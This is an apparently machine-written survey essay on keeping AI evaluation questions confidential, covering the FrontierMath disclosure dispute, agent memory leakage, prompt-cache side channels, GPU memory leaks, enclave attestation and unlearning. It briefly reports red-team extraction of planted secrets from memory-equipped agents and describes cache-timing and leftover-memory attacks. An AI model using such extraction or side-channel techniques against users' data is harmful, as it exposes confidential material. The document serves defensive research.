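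The following month, a user of the forum LessWrong pointed out that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's involvement. It then emerged that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and their solutions. People who had taken the 25% as the result of a secret test now saw that score very differently.

Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch AI's founders, apologised for the lack of openness. He said Epoch AI's contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and that it should have negotiated harder for permission to tell the contributors. He also said the two organisations had a "verbal agreement" that OpenAI would not use the problems for training. Epoch AI later explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them, and that it was preparing a set of about 50 for which OpenAI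 would receive the questions but not the solutions.

Nat McAleese, a researcher at OpenAI, said the company had not used FrontierMath to guide the development of o3 in any way. He said it had downloaded the problems long after fixing the training data, and had looked at o3's results only after choosing which version to announce. His denial went further than the agreement Besiroglu described. A developer that promises only not to train on a set of problems could still use them indirectly, for instance to choose between versions of a model.

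No evidence has emerged that OpenAI broke the agreement. But outsiders had little reason to rely on it, since it was unwritten and they could not check what it prohibited. Even Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician on the project, said that he personally believed the score but that Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it until it had run its own test. A published, signed contract would have been better, because readers could have seen what OpenAI had promised and Epoch AI would have had grounds to sue over a breach, though it would not have shown whether OpenAI complied. The actual written contract made matters worse, because its confidentiality terms kept Epoch AI from disclosing who had seen the problems.

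Epoch AI tested o3 itself in April 2025, after OpenAI released the model, and measured a score of about 10%. This did not show that the earlier figure was dishonest, because the released version differed from the one OpenAI tested in December, OpenAI had probably given the earlier version more computing power per problem, and the two tests used different sets of problems. Withholding the 50 solutions was a more useful response to the dispute. Because OpenAI never received those solutions, a reader can give some weight to a score on those problems without knowing what the company agreed to.

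## The view that a language model forgets unless it is given a memory

On this view, a language model keeps nothing from a run unless someone builds it a memory, because its weights do not change while it answers and each run starts without the context of the last. Engineers call this *stateless inference*, which means running a model so that the system stores nothing from one request for the next. People do remember what they have seen, and a contract can punish them for using it but can't make them forget it.

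Suppose a developer says its internal records show that a new model is safe to release, but it won't let outsiders read them. The developer and the evaluator could agree on an inspector model and its instructions. The inspector would read the records and return one word, "supported" or "unsupported", and the host would then delete the context. A human expert could reach the same verdict but would remember what was in the records. If either side disputed the verdict, they could repeat the inspection with a fresh copy of the same model.

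An earlier version of this idea was about people. A drug that blocks the formation of long-term memories, like the pill in Schlegel and Sun's game, would let a buyer commit, before reading a secret, to forgetting it. In online discussions, supporters point out that a language model can do the same without a drug. But a buyer who has taken the drug can no longer choose to remember, while whoever runs a language model can save its context at any time.

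### A market run by forgetful agents

Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets*, built an early version of such an inspector. Their Information Bazaar is a simulated market in which agents powered by language models buy and sell written information for the people they represent. It is meant to get around Arrow's paradox, and it relies on two abilities of the buyer's agent, which can judge a text and can then forget it. A purchase goes as follows:

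1. The buyer's agent posts a question and the most it may spend.
2. The sellers' agents search their documents and offer passages that might answer the question, each at a fixed price. The buyer's agent receives the full text of each passage.
3. The buyer's agent reads the most promising passages and decides which to buy.
4. The system erases the rejected passages from the agent's memory. The agent keeps the ones it has bought and may use them to ask further questions.
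5. The agent writes an answer for the buyer, using only the passages it has bought.

The researchers stocked the market with 725 research papers on language models and prepared 110 questions. A model had written each question from one passage, the "gold passage", so the researchers knew which passage a good buyer should choose. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 2.

In one experiment, each model chose which of three passages to buy, either after reading them or after seeing only the titles of the paper and section. After reading the passages, Llama 2 bought the gold passage alone 18.34% more often, GPT-4 17.24% and GPT-3.5 4.79%. Llama 2 also bought fewer unnecessary passages along with the gold one.

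Rahaman and colleagues then ran the whole market with Llama 2 as the buyer and GPT-4 as the judge of its answers. For the same spending, the answers tended to be better when the buyer could read information before paying for it, especially when it spent a lot. When it couldn't, the answers stopped improving after about $50 of the market's play money. Two people checked 50 of GPT-4's judgements and agreed with it about as often as they agreed with each other.

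The agents made some mistakes that would matter in an inspector. The order of the passages influenced all three models, GPT-4 the least. When the researchers offered the same information twice in different words, GPT-3.5 tended to buy both. It chose sensibly only after writing a debate between one character who wanted the best information and another who wanted to save money. All three models are more than three years old, and an inspector built on a current model would probably judge much better.

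These experiments measure what a buyer gains by reading before paying. They don't test whether a seller should believe that the agent has forgotten, because Rahaman and colleagues assume that the market acts as a regulator and controls the buyers' agents. The researchers wrote the software that erases the rejected passages, but in a real market, sellers would have to trust whoever ran it.

### Separate runs for separate secrets

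A long inspection may need many model runs, some of which do not need the secret. *Context isolation* keeps secret material in a separate run that other runs cannot read. The Bazaar uses a simple form of this, in which the agent writes its final answer without access to the passages it rejected.

An evaluation could go further by having one run plan the inspection without seeing any of the developer's records. For each document, this run would start another run with a narrow question, such as whether the tests covered cyberattacks, and the software would pass back only a yes or a no. The planning run's context would contain the answers but none of the records' text, so no later instruction could make it quote them.

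The software around the model has to enforce this separation. If two runs share a folder or a memory store, or if the software returns a paragraph of explanation instead of one word, the secret can leak from one run to the other. Context isolation protects the secret only from other runs, not from the host.

### Agents that keep notes

Models that start afresh each time struggle with long tasks, so developers increasingly give agents a memory. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of hardware protection for agents, lists four places where an agent can hold information: its context, a searchable store of documents, records of past sessions, and the weights, including small sets of extra weights trained for a particular task. Only the context goes away when a run ends.

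An agent can learn a good deal from stored experience while its weights stay fixed. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), agents stored experience from feedback they received while working, and it was still useful when the researchers gave it to a different model. Replacing the model therefore doesn't remove a secret that has entered such a store.

The weights do not always stay fixed either, because some systems use *test-time training*, which updates part of a model while it is working. According to *Beyond Perplexity* (2026), the usual evaluations of this method do not show that a model can later recall and act on what it took in. It is therefore unclear how much of a secret such a model would retain. An evaluator who relies on fixed weights would need to know that the host does not use test-time training.

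Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, measured how much agents with a memory reveal, and how much remains after a deletion. They used conversation histories from LongMemEval, a test of how well chat assistants remember past conversations. They planted secret items in the histories and later tried to make the agents disclose them. The researchers varied three parts of the design:

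- whether the memory held the full conversations, only the key facts or one-sentence summaries
- how many stored items the software added to the context for each answer
- how the software carried out a deletion

When the memory held key facts instead of full conversations, extraction of the planted items fell by 76% with Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, and by 64% with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The agents still remembered almost as much about their users. The appendix reports a smaller drop for Gemma in one configuration, with 500 histories and three stored items per answer, where the extraction rate fell from 83% to 30%, or about 64%.

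Adding more stored items to the context made extraction easier when the memory held full conversations. It made no difference when the memory held key facts, at least in LongMemEval, where each history had at most six items to retrieve. In a smaller test with longer histories, Gemma's extraction rate rose from 20% to 34% as the software retrieved more items.

Planted items probably make summaries look safer than they would be for test questions. Summarising tends to remove exact strings, such as codes, but keep facts that a model can paraphrase. The idea behind a test question is easy to paraphrase, so a summary could keep enough of it for a developer to write similar questions.

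Summaries also made deletion less reliable. When the software deleted only the original conversation, the researchers could still recover the deleted information from a summary in roughly 20% of cases. That share fell to zero only when the software purged every layer of the memory or replaced the information with a marker recording its deletion. Chen and colleagues ran this test on only 50 histories with two fairly weak models, but a more capable model would not have solved the problem, because the software had left a copy behind. An evaluator who asks an operator to delete a transcript should also ask about everything the software has derived from it.

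### What shared caches revealed

A service that gives its model no memory may still keep a key-value cache of recent requests, which lets it answer sooner when a new request begins with the same text as a recent one. When customers share a cache, one customer can therefore tell from the speed of an answer that someone else recently sent the same text.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers for prompt caching in September and October 2024. They detected it at eight, seven of which had a cache that all customers shared. OpenAI was one of the seven, but only for a model that converts text into numbers for uses such as search. The caches of the OpenAI and Anthropic chat models they tested were shared only within a customer's organisation, as both companies' documentation stated.

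The researchers informed the providers before publishing. At least five made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations, and OpenAI fixed the fault in its model. One of the researchers had co-founded Together AI, where they found no caching, but they tested every provider in the same way.

The leak could confirm a guess about what another customer had sent, but Gu and colleagues could not reconstruct an unknown prompt in practice. Someone who already had a copy of a test question might have learned that an evaluator was using it. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) gives a more pessimistic account, citing three attacks that reconstructed prompts with a 100% success rate. Gu and colleagues had examined two of these and noted that they took place mainly in simulated, controlled conditions, so the figure probably overstates the danger to customers of a commercial service.

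The simplest defence, as *Mirage* (2026) notes, is to give each customer a separate cache, although this loses the time saved when different customers' prompts begin with the same text. Researchers disagree about the size of this loss. Gu and colleagues expected separate caches to keep much of the saving, because two customers rarely send the same long opening, but *CachePrune* (2026) reports that separation removes most of it. The loss probably depends on how many customers use the same standard instructions.

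The large providers now keep their customers' caches apart. OpenAI does not share them between organisations, and Microsoft does not share them between subscriptions to its cloud. Anthropic also separates the caches of workspaces within an organisation, but not for customers who use its models through Amazon Bedrock or the version Google manages.

An evaluator can avoid some caches. Anthropic's ordinary interface caches a prompt only if the customer asks, and OpenAI's newer models have a setting that prevents a request from using the cache. But once a question is in OpenAI's cache, the customer cannot clear it, and the lifetime the customer selects is only a minimum.

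Caching can also leave a *hash*, a short fingerprint that software computes from a text. Nobody can read the text from its hash, but anyone who guesses the exact wording can check the guess against it. Google Cloud classifies the hashes from its caching of Claude prompts as "Service Data", so its additional protections for customer data do not apply to them.

### Data left on the chip

Language models usually run on graphics processors, which hold the numbers for the current calculation in a small, fast memory. *LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen and Khlaaf, 2024) showed that some of these chips did not clear that memory between programs. On an affected machine, another user's program could recover enough of the leftover data to reconstruct a chat model's response. A post of the same title by their employer, the security company Trail of Bits (2024), reported the fault in chips from Apple, Qualcomm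 and AMD. Google confirmed it in some chips from Imagination. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, said its devices were not affected. Trail of Bits suggested this might be because researchers had found similar leaks in Nvidia's chips years earlier.

Imagination released a fix in December 2023, and Apple and Qualcomm had corrected some of their devices by the announcement in January 2024. AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks* describes a new operating mode, available from May 2024, which clears the memory between programs and stops them from running at the same time. The mode can slow the processor down and is off unless an administrator enables it. The Linux kernel documentation's *AMDGPU Process Isolation* describes a similar option.

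AMD disclosed a related fault in February 2025, this time in the processor's main memory. According to AMD's *Cross-Process GPU Memory Disclosure*, newer Linux drivers fix the fault, and the company does not believe it affected products using ROCm, its software for AI and other heavy computation.

To exploit either fault, an attacker had to run a program on the same processor, so a host could have protected an evaluation by giving it its own machine. But a customer who rents a model through an API can't see which chip it runs on, who else is using that chip, or whether an administrator has turned on the option that clears the memory.

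### Telling a model to forget

If a user tells a model to forget a document, the model may reply that it has. The document is still in the context, though, and the model continues to process it with every later request in that conversation. The instruction makes the model less likely to mention the document, but a differently worded request may still lead the model to reveal it.

The experiments by Chen and colleagues show that a tester who tries only one kind of request can mistake a refusal for evidence that there is nothing to find. In one comparison, with full conversations in memory, GPT-4o-mini disclosed nothing in response to a standard attempt to override its safety rules. When the researchers simply asked for the planted item, the model disclosed it in about two thirds of cases.

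Some memory systems deliberately keep information that they leave out of their answers. *What Should an Agent Forget?* (2026) describes one that handles outdated facts. After a user changes jobs, the agent no longer gives the old employer as the current one, but it keeps the record to answer questions about the past. This is sensible for a personal assistant, but an evaluator needs the record itself to be deleted.

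| What the operator does | What may remain |
|---|---|
| Tells the model to forget | The full text, in the context |
| Replaces a long conversation with a summary | The summary, and the original in any log |
| Stops the agent from retrieving a stored item | The item, in storage |
| Deletes the original from the agent's memory | Summaries and notes made from it |
| Ends the run and discards the context | Caches, logs, stored memory and data left on the chip |
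| Also erases all of those copies | Nothing within the service |

Statelessness is a property of the whole service, including its storage, its surrounding software and its chips. Supporters of this view are right that a fresh run can't recall an earlier run if the service has stored nothing from the earlier run and the weights have not changed. But questioning a fresh run can't show that the service has stored nothing.

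The audit by Gu and colleagues is unusual because outsiders detected stored data from the service's behaviour alone. But it missed a cache that the researchers knew existed. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, announces that it caches prompts, and its responses include how much of each prompt came from the cache, but the researchers found no measurable difference in response times. A log would be even harder to detect, because a host can save a copy without affecting the response. To avoid relying on the host's word alone, an evaluator would need evidence of what software is handling its questions, such as *attestation*, a report signed by the chip that identifies the software running in an enclave.

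## The view that secure hardware can enforce forgetting

A host can say that it logs nothing and be wrong. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* gives the example of a software update that adds a new routine log, which no outsider could detect. Supporters of secure hardware want evaluators to be able to check which program will receive a question before they send it. In this approach, called *confidential computing*, the program runs in an enclave that locks the host out, and the chip reports what the enclave is running.

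### Keys that exist only while the enclave runs

Encryption usually protects data stored on a disk or sent across a network. To use the data, an ordinary computer decrypts it and holds the readable version in main memory, where the host can read it. In an enclave, main memory is also encrypted, and the readable version exists only inside the processor chip.

Trask and colleagues explain that the manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to derive a private key for signing reports. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.

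The chip encrypts each enclave's memory with a separate, temporary key, which it creates when the enclave starts and destroys when the enclave stops. No software can read this key. Programs inside the enclave also encrypt whatever they write to disk, using keys that exist only in the protected memory.

Destroying the keys therefore amounts to deleting the data. If the host secretly copied the enclave's memory and disk every minute during a test, nobody could decrypt those copies once the enclave stopped and its keys were destroyed, whereas ordinary deletion would have to erase every copy.

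Destroying the keys works only if no readable copy left the enclave while it was running. If the program sent the questions to an outside log, that copy would survive. The encryption must also stay unbroken for as long as the secret matters. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) warns that thieves could store encrypted weights until someone finds a way to decrypt them.

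Enclaves differ in how much software they protect. According to Forough and colleagues, Intel's SGX protects selected parts of an application, while Intel's newer TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. Existing software is easier to move into a virtual machine, but a flaw anywhere in that operating system could expose the secret. An enclave's *trusted computing base* is all the hardware and software that must be sound for the guarantee to hold, and a larger one is harder to check.

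### How a user checks what is running

Bursell, in *Security for AI with Confidential Computing*, imagines asking a man called Phil to run a program in an enclave. Phil says he has done so. But the reason for using an enclave was that Bursell, who heads an industry group for the technology, didn't trust Phil in the first place. The evidence has to come from the chip, through attestation. In the version Trask and colleagues describe, it works as follows:

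1. As the enclave starts, each layer of software computes a hash, or short fingerprint, of the next layer before handing control to it. These hashes are the enclave's *measurements*, and they cover everything from the firmware to the application.
2. The enclave creates a temporary pair of keys for communication and puts the public one in its report.
3. The user sends a *nonce*, a number chosen for this occasion. The chip signs a report that contains the nonce, the measurements and the public key.
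4. The user checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, looks for the nonce, and compares the measurements with those of the software it expects.
5. If everything matches, the user opens an encrypted connection tied to the enclave's public key and sends the data.

The nonce stops the host from reusing an old report from when the enclave was running different software. The public key stops the host from showing the user a genuine report and then diverting the data to another machine. Changing even one character of the program would change its hash.

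Users can't check the lowest layers in this way, because chip makers keep the code built into their processors secret. Trask and colleagues accept this, since a user already has to trust the chip maker's signature. They add that this code is the same for every customer, so a host can't alter it to spy on one of them. They also note that a user can refuse outdated versions.

### Matching a program to its source code

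On its own, a measurement shows that the enclave is running some fixed program, but not what the program does. To find out, someone has to read the source code and confirm that the running program was built from it.

This requires a *reproducible build*, meaning that the same source code always compiles to exactly the same program. Anyone can then compile the code, measure the result and compare it with the chip's report. An evaluator without engineers can rely on someone else to do this, and one honest person publishing a mismatch is enough to expose a substituted program. Ordinary build tools insert details such as the date or folder names into the program, which changes the hash.

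Few developers make their enclave software reproducible. Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026), in *They don't care about this*, examined 115 deployments of enclave software, most of them from a public list of open-source projects for SGX. For 88 of these, the developers had not provided both the source code and a reference version to compare it with. The researchers reproduced the measurements of only ten of the remaining 27, and three of those required information that was not public. In all, they could not reproduce 91% of the deployments. They also interviewed 12 developers, ten of whom said they neither prioritised reproducibility nor considered it during development.

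Most of these projects had nothing to do with testing AI models, and developers working on a confidential evaluation would have more reason to be careful. But an evaluator can't assume that a product with attestation also has a reproducible build.

Some developers don't want to publish their source code. For these cases, *Attestable Audit* (2026) adopts the attestable build, an idea from Hugenroth and colleagues. A build program hashes the private source code, compiles the code, measures the result and obtains a signed report linking the hash to the measurement. Outsiders see the hash and the measurement, but neither the source code nor the finished program. The report shows which source code the program came from, but someone the user trusts still has to read that code.

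### Two users who approve the same program

An enclave protects its user from the host, but an evaluation has two users, who also need protection from each other. Trask and colleagues illustrate the solution with a classic puzzle about two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances.

One of the two millionaires starts an enclave containing a short open-source program. The program accepts a balance from each of them, announces who has more, deletes everything and shuts down. Both millionaires read the program and check the attestation before sending anything. The one who started the enclave can switch it off but has no other special control over it. Because both have approved the same code, each knows what will happen to the numbers.

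In a model test, the weights and the questions take the place of the balances, and the program reports a score. But both sides may also want to hide some of their code, because the owner's software for running the model and the evaluator's grading method may contain trade secrets.

Trask and colleagues point out that even secret code consists of elementary operations, such as adding two arrays of numbers, that are not secret. They let each side hide parts of its code, provided those parts use only functions from an approved list. None of these functions can send data out of the enclave or store it somewhere from which it could leave. The other side then knows, without reading the hidden code, that it cannot do either of these things.

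### Approved code can still keep a copy

Attestation proves which code the enclave loaded, but it does not prove that the code is harmless. A program that sent every question to its developer could still produce a genuine attestation report. So could a program that allows remote logins, and an administrator could change the program after the user had checked the report.

In *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, Husain and Nguyen (2026) demonstrated this with a small simulation of a photo service. They wrote two versions of its software and put both on the list of approved programs. Both versions passed the same checks and returned identical files for 27 photographs. But one also kept about 48 kilobytes of data from each picture, enough to reconstruct a small version of it almost perfectly.

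Husain and Nguyen modelled their simulation on an Apple service but did not test Apple's system, and they do not suggest that Apple keeps photographs. The simulated user checked only that a program was on the list of approved programs, and a careful reader of the second version's code might well have noticed what it kept. Husain and Nguyen recommend restricting what an approved program can store or send out, and having an independent party verify these limits.

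A service can also use an enclave to keep data on purpose. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) announces a lasting memory for Google's enclave-based AI service, which protects users' data across their devices. The hardware keeps outsiders away from the data, but the program determines whether the data outlasts the request.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

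Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac, and set five requirements for the service.

| Requirement | What Apple does to meet it |
|---|---|
| Stateless computation | Deletes a request's data once it has returned the answer |
| Enforceable guarantees | Lets its machines run only code that Apple has signed, and blocks the loading of new code while they run |
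| No privileged access | Leaves out remote login and general-purpose logging, so that only predefined records can leave a machine |
| Non-targetability | Hides the user's network address behind another company's relay, so that an attacker can't steer one person's requests to a compromised machine |
| Verifiable transparency | Publishes the software images and lists their measurements in a public log that nobody can alter unnoticed |

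The user's device encrypts each request so that only machines whose measurements appear in the log can read it. Apple allows itself up to 90 days after listing a release to publish the software, so a version may handle requests before outsiders can inspect it. Inspection would then come too late for an evaluator whose questions had already been processed.

Apple also uses deletion by key destruction, but only as a backstop. Each machine creates new encryption keys for its data disk at each restart and never saves them, so data from before a restart can't be read afterward. Between restarts, the software has to delete each request. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, stress that no cryptographic protocol can by itself force a machine to forget what it has processed.

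Apple publishes the software's compiled programs but only part of its source code, and Dittmar and colleagues note that outsiders can't reproduce the builds. Between December 2025 and March 2026, they sent the service their own requests and found that its answers did not depend on earlier ones, as Apple promises. This test could not rule out a hidden log, which wouldn't have changed the answers. *PCC* (2024), by the security company Trail of Bits, adds that the promise to retain nothing can hold only while Apple uses the service just to run models. If Apple also trained models there, those models would retain something of the data.

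Trask and colleagues argue that a host could not defeat an enclave without the chip maker's help, so the user is safe unless the two collude. In its own data centres, Apple is the host and the chip maker, and it also writes the software. However, it has brought in an independent observer to monitor the checks on new machines and commissioned an outside audit of the system that prepares them for service.

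In June 2026 Apple extended the service to Google's data centres, using Intel processors and NVIDIA graphics processors. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, attestation for any component that could leak user data now relies on at least two independent vendors. This makes secret cooperation harder, but, as Husain and Nguyen observe, users must also trust more companies' firmware and supply chains. Apple still decides which software the machines may run.

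### Anthropic's design for confidential inference

Private Cloud Compute protects a user's question from Apple, but it does not need to protect the model, because Apple controls both the model and the software. The 2025 paper by Anthropic and Pattern Labs, a security company now called Irregular, covers protecting both the user's question and the model. It involves a model owner, a user and a host, none of whom has to trust the others. In an evaluation, the evaluator would be the user. The paper sets out design principles and does not describe a service that Anthropic runs.

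The enclave contains a general-purpose program that loads a model and runs it on the user's input. The program holds no secrets of its own, so all three parties can read its code. It can also run many different models without frequent changes, which means that an evaluator wouldn't need to audit a new program for every test. The weights and questions reach it in the following steps:

1. The owner encrypts the weights, which can then sit in ordinary cloud storage. The key to decrypt them stays in a *key management system*, which releases keys only under fixed rules.
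2. The enclave starts and sends this system an attestation report containing a temporary public key.
3. The system checks the report, encrypts the decryption key with the temporary public key and sends it back, so only that enclave can use it.
4. The enclave decrypts the weights inside its protected memory.
5. The user checks the enclave's attestation too, and encrypts the questions so that only the enclave can read them.

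The most convenient place for the key management system is the host's cloud service, but an attacker who took over the owner's cloud account could then change the rules and decrypt the weights. The owner could instead run the system on its own machine or inside the enclave. RAND's security standards for the most dangerous models effectively require running it inside the enclave.

If the model's owner compiles the program alone, the user can't be sure that the owner hasn't added a way to copy the questions. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore recommend a reproducible build or, failing that, tools that compare the compiled program with its source code.

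The design covers only the copy of the weights in use, so a thief could still steal an unprotected backup. The paper also allows for systems that cache prompts or retrieve stored data. An evaluator that wants its questions forgotten would have to check that the program it approves does neither, or that any cache or data store disappears when the enclave stops.

### The link to the graphics processor

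Language models run on graphics processors, which are separate chips from the main processor, so an enclave on the main processor alone would have to send the weights and questions to an unprotected chip. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two solutions. The system can use a graphics processor with its own enclave features, or it can reserve an ordinary one for the enclave. The second option leaves data unencrypted as it moves between the chips, and they warn that it is "not airtight".

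NVIDIA offers the first option on its H100 and later processors. As NVIDIA explains, the main processor blocks the graphics processor from reading the enclave's memory directly. Data therefore goes through a *bounce buffer*, an area of memory that both chips can reach. The sender encrypts the data and puts it in the buffer, and the receiver copies it out and decrypts it.

This detour slows data transfers but hardly affects the speed of calculations. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, tested a newer NVIDIA chip, the B300, with and without protection. With protection on, the chip multiplied large tables of numbers at 99.8% of its normal speed, but the rate at which one program could send data to it fell from 55 to 11 gigabytes per second. Each transfer took about a third of a millisecond to set up, however small it was, and transfers that would normally overlap ran one at a time.

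Software that sends many small messages slows down the most. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that protection raised the time needed to send one command from 3.5 to 15.7 microseconds. They then simulated a text-generation step of about 181 commands. With protection, the step took 2.4 times as long when the software sent the commands one at a time, but only 4% longer when it bundled them into a single package. Both teams work for companies that offer confidential computing, but their explanations agree, and anyone with the hardware could repeat the measurements.

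According to Yin and Wang, the graphics processor blocks outside access to its memory but, unlike the main processor, does not encrypt it. Destroying a key would therefore not erase the weights or questions there, so the system has to clear the memory before someone else uses the chip.

The largest models need several graphics processors working together. NVIDIA's newer chips encrypt the traffic between them, but on the B300 system the host still runs the software that controls the connections. Yin and Wang found that the user's attestation doesn't yet cover this software. Forough and colleagues make the broader point about enclaves that protecting one component doesn't automatically protect the others.

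NVIDIA's system is easy to adopt because existing programs run on it unchanged. But *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) describes it as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect, so outsiders must take much of its design on trust. Other AI chips are gaining similar features. In November 2026, TechRadar reported on Google's first confidential version of its own AI chip, the TPU, which Google pairs with AMD processors (*Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips*).

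### From a promise to a statement about code

An enclave lets an evaluator check, before sending questions to a host, that only a program built from particular source code will receive them. If that code deletes the questions and sends no copy elsewhere, the evaluator does not need to rely on the host's good intentions.

*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) proves a version of this claim for services that pass requests on to language models. It assumes that:

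- compiling the source code always gives the same program
- nobody can find two programs with the same measurement
- nobody can forge the operator's signature
- the chip signs reports only for software that an enclave has really loaded

If a user has audited the source code and accepts only the matching measurement, any readable data the user's software releases will reach only an enclave running that program. The paper also considers an operator that signs its source code and records it in a public log. The chance that an attacker could get a user to accept a program without such a record is then limited by:

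P(false acceptance) ≤ P(forged signature) + P(matching hashes) + P(inconsistent log)

With sound cryptography and an honest log, all three terms on the right are tiny. The proof assumes that the hardware works, so the formula has no term for a chip that is broken or attacked. The proof also doesn't cover mistakes by whoever read the source code.

Even so, attestation protects the evaluator in a way that a contract can't, because the evaluator can check the enclave first and withhold the secret if the check fails. A breach of contract is discovered, if at all, only after the secret has been shared. A company can also change its retention terms or add a log without an outsider noticing, but any change to an enclave's program changes its measurement.

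The model's owner has its own reason to keep the enclave secure. The essay *private ai clouds are the future of inference* points out that the same boundary can protect both the weights and the users' questions, so stealing the weights would mean breaking the protection that the users rely on.

The essay also argues that a subpoena can't force a provider to hand over questions it can't read. If the API requests in the New York Times case had gone to an enclave that kept no log and had since shut down, OpenAI would have had nothing readable to preserve. A court might still order a company to install software that saves future requests. But the new software would have a different measurement, and an evaluator who checked the measurement could stop before sending the next question.

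## The view that a trained model can be made to unlearn

Deleting logs or shutting down an enclave can't remove a test question that has entered a model's weights. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that, across 20 benchmarks, some base models reproduced complete test questions and reference answers that were not in their input. Developers build finished products on such models, so a leak can spread to models whose makers never saw the questions. Supporters of unlearning think a developer can repair the weights instead of discarding them.

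The effect of a leak sometimes fades without any repair. In *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), researchers added answers from seven benchmarks to a model's training data and found that much of the resulting advantage disappeared as training went on. But *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) found that later training only masked the advantage. After fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower task, the models again outscored clean models by more than 2% in nearly every case.

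### Exact and approximate unlearning

Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, define success by comparison with a model that never saw the data. Training involves chance, because software picks the starting weights and the order of the examples at random. Two runs on the same data therefore produce different models, and the definition has to compare the whole range of models that each procedure might produce. Let *A* be the training procedure, *U* the unlearning procedure, *d* the leaked question and *D* the rest of the data. Unlearning is *exact* if:

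distribution of U(A(D + d), d) = distribution of A(D)

*Approximate unlearning* tolerates a difference. According to Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile*, a method counts as certified if its designers can prove a limit ε on the distance between the two:

distance between the two distributions ≤ ε

Approximate methods for large models rarely come with a useful proof of this kind. Their designers instead test whether the model behaves as if it had forgotten.

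### Retraining only part of a model

The obvious exact method is to remove the question from the data and train again from scratch, which costs about as much as the original training. Bourtoule and colleagues reduce the cost by planning for deletion in advance:

1. The developer divides the training data at random into equal parts, called *shards*.
2. It trains a separate model on each shard and lets no information pass between them.
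3. To answer a question, the models vote.
4. To delete an item, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it.

With a million documents in 20 shards, deleting one document means retraining on 49,999 documents instead of 999,999, a twentieth of the work. The developer can reduce the work further by training each model on its shard one slice at a time and keeping a copy of the weights before each new slice. Retraining then starts from the copy made just before the slice that contained the deleted document.

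The saving shrinks quickly as more data must be deleted. If 60 leaked questions are scattered at random over the 20 shards, about 19 shards will contain at least one. Many benchmarks have hundreds of questions. Bourtoule and colleagues measured the following results with 20 shards of 50 slices each.

| Task | Deletion requests | Speed-up over full retraining | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase (shopping records) | 8 | 4.63 times | Under 2 points |
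| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 18 | 2.45 times | Under 2 points |
| ImageNet (photographs of 1,000 kinds of object) | 39 | 1.36 times | 19.45 points |

Each model is trained on only a fraction of the data, which reduces accuracy most on hard tasks. Starting from an already trained model cut the accuracy loss on ImageNet to about 2 points, but this doesn't help if that earlier model was trained on the leaked data. A language model depends on a huge and varied body of text, so replacing it with 20 weaker models is unattractive.

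The guarantee is also limited to deletion requests that do not depend on the published models, as *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) explains. It therefore does not cover a request made because the model has just recited the evaluator's questions. The paper extends the guarantee to such requests by assigning data to each shard independently.

*Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) describes another exact method, which keeps a single model. The developer records every random choice during training and regularly saves copies of the weights. To delete data, the developer goes back to a copy saved before the model trained on it and repeats the training from there with the deleted items blanked out. On a model with 2.8 billion weights, this reproduced every number in a separate reference run that had also left out a random 5% of the data. However, the developer has to set up the recording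 before training, and scattered deletions can require repeating nearly all of the training.

### Adjusting the finished weights

Most methods for language models start from the finished weights and change them a little. The developer assembles a *forget set*, which holds the material to remove, and a *retain set*, which stands for everything the model should still know. Software then adjusts the weights to minimise a combined loss:

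L = L(forget) + α · L(retain)

The first term penalises the model for what it retains of the forget set, and the second for getting worse at everything else. α sets the balance between them. *Gradient ascent* reverses ordinary training on the forget set, making the correct text less likely. *Negative preference optimization* treats that text as an answer the model should avoid, which does less damage than gradient ascent. *RMU* scrambles the model's intermediate calculations when it processes material from the forget set.

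Unlearning methods are designed to change a model's weights only slightly. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) note in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* that three popular benchmarks use learning rates of at most 0.00001. The learning rate sets the size of each adjustment to the weights. Meta trained its Llama 3 8B model at a rate of up to 0.0003, thirty times as high.

The case for these methods is strongest when the harm has already happened and someone has a right to a remedy. Article 17 of the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, lets people demand the erasure of their personal data, and no company can retrain a large model for every request. Stanford HAI's *A New Approach to the Data-Deletion Conundrum* (2021) describes a sensible compromise of deleting approximately now and retraining fully later, when it is cheaper. But *Learning to Unlearn, Failing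 to Forget?* (Aslam, Khosrowi and Nagshi, 2025) warns that approximate deletion may not satisfy strict legal requirements. Test questions are rarely personal data, so an evaluator would usually need a contractual right to deletion.

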